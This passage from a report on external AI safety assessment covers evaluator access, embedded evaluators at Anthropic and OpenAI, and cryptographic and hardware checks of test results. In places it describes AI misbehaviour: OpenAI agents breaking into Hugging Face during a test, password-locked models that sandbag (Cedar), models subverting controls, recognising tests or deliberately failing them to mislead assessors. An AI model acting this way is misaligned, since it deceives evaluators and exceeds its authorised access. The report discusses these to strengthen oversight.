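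Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had early or privileged access. Even those few mostly worked through a black-box interface. Assessments were one-off, although companies often updated their systems afterwards, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

Assessors sometimes had better access to information than to the model itself. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models committing sabotage, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1. Black-box access also improved in early 2026, when four companies gave METR the raw reasoning traces of their best internal models.

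People without such an agreement have to rely on what companies publish. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, and found that a reader could directly verify 21% of them using only the information released with each claim. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context in which the developer ran the test.

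This was a small proof of concept using Chaudhury's own scoring method, so another reader might get a different percentage. The result suggests that developers could fix part of the problem without giving outsiders access, by wording claims precisely and publishing the full test procedure. It doesn't show that the remaining 79% of claims were false.

### Why developers hold back

The most serious objection to wider access is the risk of theft. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers used output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. With activations and gradients, an attacker might recover parts of the weights. A dishonest assessor could also use a helpful-only model to carry out a real cyberattack, and an honest one could be hacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one,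 and probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the other. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but criminals who can't break into a developer may target its assessors instead.

Assessors can also leak secrets without copying a file. Someone who works with two competing developers may learn a training technique at one and mention it at the other. And access takes up the time of a developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busy weeks before a release.

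Most of the replies involve letting assessors use a model without having a copy. In a structured interface, the assessor requests a fine-tuning run or a set of activations, and the developer's servers do the work and return the result. Assessors can also work at the developer's offices, on its machines, with accounts that expire and logs of everything they open. A secure enclave, an isolated area of hardware, can keep both the developer's weights and the assessor's tests private, although current versions require everyone to be online at once. To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single liaison for each assessment.

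These measures protect files better than they protect knowledge, since an assessor who reads about a training method on site still knows it after leaving. Developers can use confidentiality agreements or withhold the most sensitive facts, but some of those facts, such as the model's architecture, affect how much an assessor can rely on a reasoning trace.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often pay for outside assessments that no law requires. But these payments show only that companies find the current, limited assessments worthwhile.

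### What the rules require

In the European Union, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, appropriate can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues believe these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

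Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, signatories must give external evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety measures, along with their reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are similar.

A standard based on best practice depends on what developers already do. If most of them offer only black-box access, a developer can argue that this is accepted practice, however little it reveals about a model that hides an ability. The 20-day figure is easier to enforce because anyone can count the days.

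In the United States, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. This wording doesn't specify how much the evaluator may see, who pays for the work or where the findings go. A company could reasonably claim to have kept its promise by signing a contract for three weeks of black-box testing.

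### The pledges of September 2026

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the more demanding promise to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

The promises followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests would also catch dangerous abilities too late, since a company's own staff and agents may use a model for months before its release.

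On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team such access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what was removed.

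Anthropic withholds architectural details from METR because it fears leaks, as METR also works for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when a risk assessment really needs them. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

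Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture and will fund its work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

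OpenAI took a month longer and offered less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the research group Transluce, and the company Goodfire, which analyses the internals of models. Depending on what each assessment needs, they receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data.

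Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team can query intermediate checkpoints and study reasoning traces from training, but only for agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the material is unfavourable.

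Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

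If an employee tells Apollo that a model did much better in an unpublished test, Apollo can't publish the claim unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise of access like an employee's. An OpenAI researcher, for example, does not need approval for each colleague he or she talks to.

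Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

None of the four OpenAI assessments is mainly meant to find the limits of a model's dangerous abilities. For a regulator who wants to know what a model cannot do, that matters as much as the assessments' terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests of alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended. Goodfire's work on internals is the closest to white-box analysis, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.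 Apollo's study of whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable could help assessors decide how far to trust a reasoning trace that shows no sign of subversion.

The public may also see much less than the assessors do. In November, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating, based on interviews and internal data that included test scores for unreleased models. The project was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up too. A regulator who reads the published version has to trust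 METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic removed.

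## How can a result be verified when the assessor may not see the weights?

Even if a test is well designed, a regulator who receives the result from the developer can doubt whether the developer ran it as reported and whether the tested model is the one customers use.

Researchers who study whether a provider runs the model it claims to run usually worry about companies trying to save money. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, give the example of a provider that charges for an expensive model and secretly answers with a weaker one. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer might instead be tempted to submit a weak model and sell a stronger one. Outside evaluators currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one in service, as Help Net Security points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its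 provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

An assessor with the weights could rerun the test to check the score and compare files to check that the tested model is the one in use. Without the weights, the assessor needs other evidence that the score came from the tested model and that this model is the one in use.

### Fixing the model with a commitment

The first part of that link is a commitment, a short published code that ties the developer to one file without revealing it. A developer can make one by putting the weights through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a code of, for example, 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. A developer that publishes the code before a test therefore can't later pass off another file as the one tested.

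Commitments would have helped with Claude Mythos Preview, whose weights changed between AISI's tests in April and May while its name stayed the same. Two different codes would have shown everyone that the April result belonged to an older version. They would not have shown how much had changed, because a trivial correction and a new hacking skill would each produce a code unrelated to the old one.

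A commitment also doesn't show which model is running. The developer could publish a commitment to one weights file and run another, so something has to tie the commitment to the computation.

### A test inside an enclave

One option is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement of what software the enclave has loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for testing AI models with such hardware.

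Suppose a regulator wants to know how a closed model does on a secret set of hacking questions. The developer won't hand over the weights, and the regulator won't hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model on them. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the test works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a public key and a matching secret key. The chip signs a statement that contains the public key and a hash of the software.
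2. The developer and the regulator check this statement. The developer then encrypts the weights and the regulator encrypts the questions and marking code, in such a way that only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave hashes everything it has received, runs the test and calculates a single overall score.
4. The chip signs a statement linking the hashes of the weights, questions and marking code to the score. The enclave publishes this in a public log.
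5. Later, a customer connects to another enclave, which loads the developer's model and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave stops. If they match, every reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the customer's prompt and the test score.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three steps for checking an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the software hash must match a version the checker trusts, and the attestation must include a random number the checker has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.

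The log settles the first doubt and the customer's enclave settles the second, but only for customers who connect this way, so a developer could still serve a different model to everyone else. The hash has to cover the system's tools and instructions as well as its weights. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, surrounding software and standing instructions its enclaves may run.

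### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages. The enclaves had little memory and no GPUs, the chips that normally run language models, so the researchers used ordinary processors and compressed the model to 4 bits per weight.

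| | Enclave | Same processors, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of using a GPU, but these prices show that this is the ratio without an enclave. The enclave roughly doubles the price, so the full ratio is about 48.

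The prototype would be too slow for AISI's longest tests. At 1.84 tokens per second, one 100-million-token attempt at the simulated industrial plant would take about 630 days, compared with less than 6 days on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that include a GPU to cut the overhead to as little as 5 times, but the technology they considered could not combine several GPUs in one enclave, which large models usually need.

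Compression is a more awkward problem for an assessor who wants an upper limit on ability. The design lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. But the full model will often be better. In the prototype, it scored 7.5 points higher on general knowledge, partly because it also had room for longer texts. A low score for the compressed model is therefore weak evidence that the full model would score low.

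An overall score also leaves out the model's reasoning trace and its mistakes. The marking code could presumably release transcripts to the regulator, but that would reveal more about the model.

Both sides have to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found attacks on enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can rely on whichever maker they trust. This makes a false score easier to detect but increases the risk of theft, since a flaw in any one enclave could expose the weights.

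### How a proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model produced a certain output, without the verifier having to trust any hardware maker. The prover, usually the developer, commits to the weights and sends evidence that they turn a given input into that output. The verifier can check this evidence but learns nothing else about the weights.

A language model's computation is mostly multiplying numbers and adding up the products, so a proof of its computation consists largely of claims about sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual tool for such claims, the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum without adding up its terms.

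Suppose the terms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the prover claims that they add up to 10. The terms are the values of this formula when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y*

The prover first adds the two versions of the formula, with *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, and sends the result, 3 + 4*x*. The verifier puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10. It then picks a random value, say *x* = 5, for which the prover's expression gives 23.

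The prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) and *g*(5, 1) add up to 23. It sends *g*(5, *y*) = 11 + *y*, and the verifier confirms that 11 + 12 = 23. The verifier then picks another random value, *y* = 7, for which the prover's formula gives 18. The verifier has to check only this one value against the commitment, and *g*(5, 7) is 1 + 10 + 7 = 18.

A prover who claimed a total of 11 would have to start with a false expression, such as 3 + 5*x*. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most. Unless the verifier happens to pick that point, the prover must defend another false claim, which the last check exposes. In real systems, the verifier picks from so many numbers that it is very unlikely to hit that point. A sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms.

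For steps in a language model that are not sums or products, the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a fixed table of correct pairs. It also masks its messages with random numbers to hide the weights. The prover and verifier don't need to be in contact. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that a prover can derive the verifier's random choices from a hash, which makes a self-contained proof that anyone can check later.

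### Proofs of scores and of training

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to benchmark results, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. The developer proves the model's output for each item in a dataset and packages the proofs into a certificate for the overall score. A customer can check the certificate without access to the weights.

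ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also covers training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages. The developer first commits to the training data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for the result of any calculation on the data and weights, with a proof that it is correct. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, ZkAudit has successfully run audits on an image-recognition model and a recommendation model, including checks for censorship and copyrighted material.

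An assessor could use the same method to ask how many training documents describe a certain virus, without reading any of them. An answer of zero would be evidence about the model's knowledge that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. But a proof of training is far harder to produce than a proof of one reply, and a model may work out facts that no document in its training data states.

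### Are large language models within reach?

Several recent papers still consider proofs impractical. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that proofs require too much computation, and Bicakci agreed in April 2026 for models with tens of billions of parameters. In August, Allen and colleagues called the technology early-stage infrastructure. Much of this pessimism goes back to zkLLM, a 2024 system that took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, but newer systems are much faster.

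| System | Model | Speed on one GPU | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | Yes |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | Yes, according to the company |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |

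The first two rows come from Xia and colleagues. The GPUs differ, so the speeds aren't strictly comparable. Attestable, a company with no stated connection to the enclave prototype, published its figures in a blog post. It has not released its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve, from Anthropic and collaborators, is the strongest evidence that the pessimists are out of date, because anyone can inspect the code and the model, Llama 4 Maverick, is large. The result is slightly less impressive than the model's size suggests, since Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Help Net Security reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. Generating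 the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

That takes far too much computation to do for every reply a company sends, but the company could do it for a test or a random sample of replies. At FlashProve's speed, a benchmark of 500 questions with 1,024 tokens each would take one GPU less than an hour and a half.

### What the fast proofs leave out

The result of a hacking test is much harder to prove than the answers to a set of short questions. FlashProve can handle 1,024 tokens of text and Sable 16,384, whereas the models in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments worked with up to 130,000 before the software condensed their notes. A proof about the model also wouldn't cover the machines it attacks. A developer that ran the simulated network could feed the model false replies and correctly prove that the model responded badly to them.

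*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out two further gaps in FlashProve. First, a proof by default confirms only the model's most likely next token. This is enough for a multiple-choice answer, but the rest of a longer reply gets only a looser, optional check. Second, a reply that somebody has cut short still passes as a valid shorter reply. A developer that wanted a low score could therefore stop the model just before it wrote the working part of an exploit. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop.

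FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which normally makes a model answer differently each time. An assessor who wants to know whether a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts needs this variation. Sable can prove sampled replies, and it uses random numbers that depend on a value from the client. Otherwise, a developer could choose its own random numbers, run a test twenty times and prove only the worst result.

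Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, so he recommends the current version only for open models. FlashProve hides the weights but needs a new commitment after about 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without that limit.

Both systems prove the behaviour of an adapted model that calculates with whole numbers, because ordinary fractional arithmetic on GPUs gives slightly different results from one run to the next. On standard texts, Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and he reports about 91% to 93% agreement for FlashProve. If a developer tests the adapted version but serves the original, the proof doesn't cover the model being served, which is slightly different.

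None of this is in routine use. The FlashProve paper doesn't guarantee that its text, the formally checked protocol and the running code match exactly. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, there are currently no plans to use FlashProve at Anthropic or elsewhere.

Proofs about training are less developed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent governance studies consider them promising but impractical for the largest models, though they dispute this assessment. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how a finished model performs on a 512-token text that the auditor chooses, rather than proving every training step. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, this took 16 to 131 seconds. The proofs cover only some of the model's operations, and the commitment takes about two minutes per billion parameters.

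### Repeating part of the computation

If proving a whole computation takes too much computing, the assessor can have parts of it repeated. Jin and colleagues built a system called AFTUNE that does this. The provider publishes a hash of the model and runs it on ordinary GPUs. The provider also divides the model into blocks of several layers and gives the client hashes of the numbers that pass from each block to the next. The client later picks some blocks at random, and an enclave recalculates them. Since the enclave loads only one block at a time, the model can be much larger than the enclave's memory.

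If a provider has swapped the entire model, every block will be wrong and a single check should reveal it. A small change is harder to catch. If the provider alters one block in 100 and the client checks 10, the chance of detection is 10%. It would take 29 such audits to reach 95%, assuming the provider makes the same kind of change every time.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) samples much smaller pieces. The provider commits to every activation, and the verifier checks the arithmetic along one random path from the output back to the input. Committing to a full run took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 7B. But the method reveals the weights on the chosen path. Allen and colleagues add that such methods are good at detecting a substituted model, but that nobody has yet made them secure against a provider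 who invents a false record of the computation.

Detecting substitution is easier when a second party may have the weights. *TOPLOC* stores a compact fingerprint of a model's activations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, which a verifier compares with those from its own run of the model. In the paper's own tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision without a false alarm. An assessor could use it on an open model, or a government institute that already holds the weights could check replies for everyone else.

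| Method | Cost | Secrecy of the weights | Whom the assessor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test in an enclave | About twice the price on the same processors in the 2025 prototype; far more if the enclave has no GPU | Hidden unless someone breaks the enclave | The chip maker and the enclave's software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 72 to 94 times normal GPU use for FlashProve | Hidden, though the model's design is public | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof |
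| Sampled re-execution in an enclave | Some extra storage and hashing, plus the sampled blocks | Hidden unless someone breaks the enclave | The chip maker, and luck, since unsampled blocks may be wrong |

Enclaves are currently more practical for the tests in this report because they can run long attempts and include the simulated network. Proofs suit short answers and cases where the parties can't agree on a chip maker, as may happen between rival states.

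### Replaying a test in public

Anyone can repeat a published test of an open model by downloading the weights, confirming that the hash matches and running the same questions. For the results to match exactly, the developer must also publish the software, settings and random numbers, and fix the order of the arithmetic. Allen and colleagues describe software that produces exact matches across different types of GPU, and another system that accepts small differences within tested limits.

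Outsiders can't replay a test on a closed model right away, but the developer could prepare for a later replay. It would publish the hash at release, record the complete test in an enclave and leave a copy of the weights with a third party. It would also commit to releasing the weights on a set date or under a set condition, such as once open models are better than the closed model at every dangerous task. Outsiders could then confirm that the hash, weights and transcripts match.

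Such a replay would come too late for the original decision, but the prospect of it might discourage a developer from faking a result. It would also let people try better prompts and training on the old weights. If the developer had claimed that the model lacked an ability, people could check whether that was true, and regulators would learn how far to trust similar claims about newer models. A full public transcript of tests on hacking or biology could be dangerous, so the replay might have to be limited to approved assessors.

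### An authentic low score

All these methods certify that a particular computation took place, but not that the test measured what the model can do. Bicakci draws the same distinction for grant applications, where an attestation can show that the declared model read the unaltered proposal but not that it judged the proposal fairly.

Cedar, one of the password-locked models in the auditing game, would pass every check. Its hash would match, the enclave would run the test correctly, and the chip would sign the low score that Cedar actually got. Customers would receive the same model that was tested, but it would perform far better for anyone who knew the password.

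Scaramuzza and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars behaved differently during official tests. The software detected when a car was being tested, but the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, so a hash would have shown no change.

Verification can still improve the evidence if it makes a better test possible. Schnabl and colleagues note that an enclave could fine-tune a model before testing it. A regulator could therefore have the enclave train the committed weights on a correct demonstration, the step that exposed Cedar, and sign the scores from before and after training. The developer would keep its weights secret, and the regulator would get some of the benefits of grey-box access.

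The higher score would still be only a lower bound on what the system can do. An upper bound would need other evidence, such as a mathematical limit on what the weights can compute.

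## Can a system be designed so that outsiders can work out its abilities?

For some robots, an assessor can determine exactly what each action requires and changes, because only a short list of facts could matter. Siddharth Srivastava, Pulkit Verma and colleagues at Arizona State University have studied what such a system must offer to make this possible. It only has to answer one type of question, and doesn't have to reveal its code or explain its decisions.

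### Putting a plan to the system

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, apply this idea to planning systems, which choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The assessor picks a starting situation and a plan, such as "load the package, drive to the shop, unload". The system runs the plan in a simulator and returns the number of steps it completed and the final situation.

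The assessor needs the names of the system's actions, a compatible simulator, and a vocabulary of facts that software can check in the simulator, such as "the package is at the depot". The assessor then tries to describe each action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before it can run) and its effects (the facts it changes).

There are far too many possible descriptions to test one by one. Before an action, a fact may have to be true, have to be false, or not matter. Afterwards, it may become true, become false or stay the same. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, since an action that requires a fact to be true doesn't need to make it true again, and the same goes for false. That leaves seven combinations for each pair of action and fact, so two actions and five facts give 7¹⁰ possible descriptions, or about 280 million.

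The algorithm avoids this by working on one blank at a time. It takes two partial descriptions that differ only in that blank and searches for a plan on which they predict different results. It then asks the system what the plan's result would be and discards any description that the answer contradicts. Discarding a partial description also rules out every fuller description built on it, so a single answer can eliminate millions of candidates.

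### A truck with two unknown preconditions

Suppose a delivery robot has one action, loading a package onto a truck at the depot. The assessor doesn't know whether the truck has to be there, or whether the package does. For each of them, being at the depot could be required, forbidden or irrelevant, which gives nine possible descriptions. Three questions are enough to find the right one:

| Truck at depot | Package at depot | Result | Descriptions discarded | Left |
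|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Loads | Five that forbid the truck or the package to be there | 4 |
| Yes | No | Fails | Two in which the package's position is irrelevant | 2 |
| No | Yes | Fails | One in which the truck's position is irrelevant | 1 |

The remaining description requires both to be at the depot. The two failures are informative because of the successful run. If the assessor had started with the second question, they couldn't have told whether the robot failed because the package was missing or because the truck was in the way. After an unexplained failure, the real algorithm searches for a situation in which the action works, then checks the differences one at a time.

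The answers also show what an action changes. If the assessor tells the robot to load the same package twice, it stops after the first step, because loading has removed the package from the depot.

### What the procedure guarantees

Verma and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that every description left at the end is functionally equivalent to the true one. An assessor can therefore use such a description to work out what the system can't do as well as what it can. If no sequence of actions in the description leads to a result, the system can't produce that result with those actions.

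The proof assumes that the system's behaviour fits this form of description and that the assessor's vocabulary can express it. It also assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, that the simulator is accurate, and that the system runs each plan as given.

The researchers tested the method on ten standard planning problems and two simulated games in which the system's answers were images. For the games, they wrote software to detect each fact in a picture. The table shows five of the twelve tests. The number of blanks is calculated as two for every pair of fact and action, one for the precondition and one for the effect.

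| Test | Facts | Actions | Blanks | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |
| Sokoban (images) | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 |
| Doors (images) | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 |

The method found the correct description in both games, although Doors took more questions than its size would suggest.

It matters whether an assessor can choose the questions. The researchers compared their method with FAMA, which learns from recordings of a system's actions, in this case randomly generated ones. FAMA sometimes came close to the right description sooner than their method, but its accuracy kept rising and falling, so there was no clear point at which to stop. An assessor who receives only a developer's logs of past runs could have the same difficulty.

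### A robot in a café

Real robots sometimes drop things, so the same action can have several results. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the method to such cases. In its example, a café robot that tries to pick up a can succeeds 70% of the time, runs out of charge 20% of the time, and otherwise changes nothing.

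Because the right next step now depends on what has just happened, the assessor gives the robot a policy instead of a fixed plan. The policy specifies an action for each situation that could arise, and the assessor has the robot follow it several times. The algorithm first works out which results are possible, then estimates their probabilities by counting how often each one occurred.

The researchers tried this on a simulated Fetch robot, a mobile robot with an arm, that served food and cleared tables in a café. The learned description predicted the probabilities of the robot's results almost exactly. On four other simulated systems, the method needed at most 4% as many samples as an existing method, GLIB-G, to reach the accuracy at which GLIB-G levelled off.

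Verma and colleagues distinguish two properties of a correct description. It is sound if the robot can produce every result it allows, and complete if it allows every result the robot can produce. An upper bound on the robot's abilities requires completeness. Their proof guarantees completeness only if the assessor's vocabulary has a term for every fact that matters, so a vocabulary with no term for a hidden password would not qualify. The estimated probabilities approach the true ones as repetitions increase, provided the assessor can tell the possible results apart.

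In the café experiment, the assessor's algorithm judged the robot by its actions. A robot with a reliable built-in simulator could instead assess its own competence. Verma and colleagues suggested in the earlier paper that the assessor ask the robot what it expects to happen if it carries out a plan. The resulting description would reflect the robot's own view of its abilities, and the assessor could compare it with a description based on actual runs to find the actions the robot is wrong about.

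### Skills that nobody listed

Outsiders may learn little about what a system can achieve from a list of its actions. In a video game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, every player has the same few keystrokes, but only some can defeat a certain monster. A software update could give a system this skill without adding a keystroke.

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, look for a system's skills without starting from a list of them. They give the system random tasks, record the situations it passes through, and translate those situations into the user's vocabulary. Each change from one situation to the next becomes a candidate skill. They then question the system to establish when it can use each skill and what the skill changes. In a game, for example, they might learn that the player can defeat the monster when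 standing next to it. In user studies, people found these descriptions easier to understand and reason with than the keystrokes.

Verma and colleagues argue that developers could give regulators this kind of simulator access while keeping their software private. But the method considers only skills that the random tasks bring out, so it can miss an ability that the system uses only in rare circumstances.

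### Why language-model agents are harder

An agent built on a language model may have no fixed list of actions. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts earlier agents, which usually had well-structured inputs and outputs, with modern ones, some of which can run any Python program they write. "Run a program" is a single entry in a list of tools, but its preconditions and effects depend on the program, so no assessor can write them all down.

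The agent's behaviour also varies. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, an agent that draws charts may use different software, or even different data, each time it receives the same request. Turning off the randomness in the model wouldn't fully solve this, because the websites and other programs the agent works with can change between runs. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset about leaves, it plotted simulated data. A user who knew only that the agent could run code and draw charts would not have expected this.

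There is no faithful simulator for most of what such agents do. A warehouse simulator has to represent a limited number of boxes and shelves, but a simulated company network leaves out many things that affect a real attack. The Last Ones, for example, has no defenders. A capable model may also recognise the simulation and behave differently in it.

Dishonest answers would be the most serious problem. Suppose the delivery robot can load a package wherever the truck is, but deliberately fails the third test in the table. The algorithm discards the true description and concludes that the robot can load a package only when the truck is at the depot. If the robot keeps failing in the same way, no later answer will reveal the mistake. The procedure would fail just as easily with a password-locked model.

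### What agents declare today

Agents publish descriptions of what they can do, mainly so that other software can find and use them. The best-known format is the agent card of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026.

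An agent card is a structured file that gives the agent's name, provider, version, web address, security requirements and skills. In an Agentic AI Foundation sample, a skill has a name, a short description, tags, examples, and its input and output types. None of these fields gives a success rate or a limit. The card also has a "capabilities" field, but in the sample this covers technical features such as whether the agent can stream its reply.

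A skill's absence from the card is not evidence that the agent lacks it, because the provider lists only the services it wants to offer, and the model behind them can usually do much more. The public card may also not be the full declaration, since Google Cloud's list of the card's fields includes one for whether the agent supports an extended card for authenticated users.

One goal of the protocol, according to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, is to let agents work together without access to each other's internals. A version of the project's roadmap published by the Linux Foundation includes a plan to investigate a method called QuerySkill(), which would let one agent check whether another has a skill that is not on its card. The method resembles the question-and-answer interface for planners, but the reply would presumably be a statement about the skill rather than a run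 in a simulator.

A list of tools and permissions would be more useful to an assessor than a list of skills. Bansal and colleagues suggest that users need to know, among other things, what information an agent can access and whether it can make permanent changes, reach the internet, or run code with elevated privileges. An assessor can check these against the settings of the computers involved, without asking the model.

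### What a signature proves

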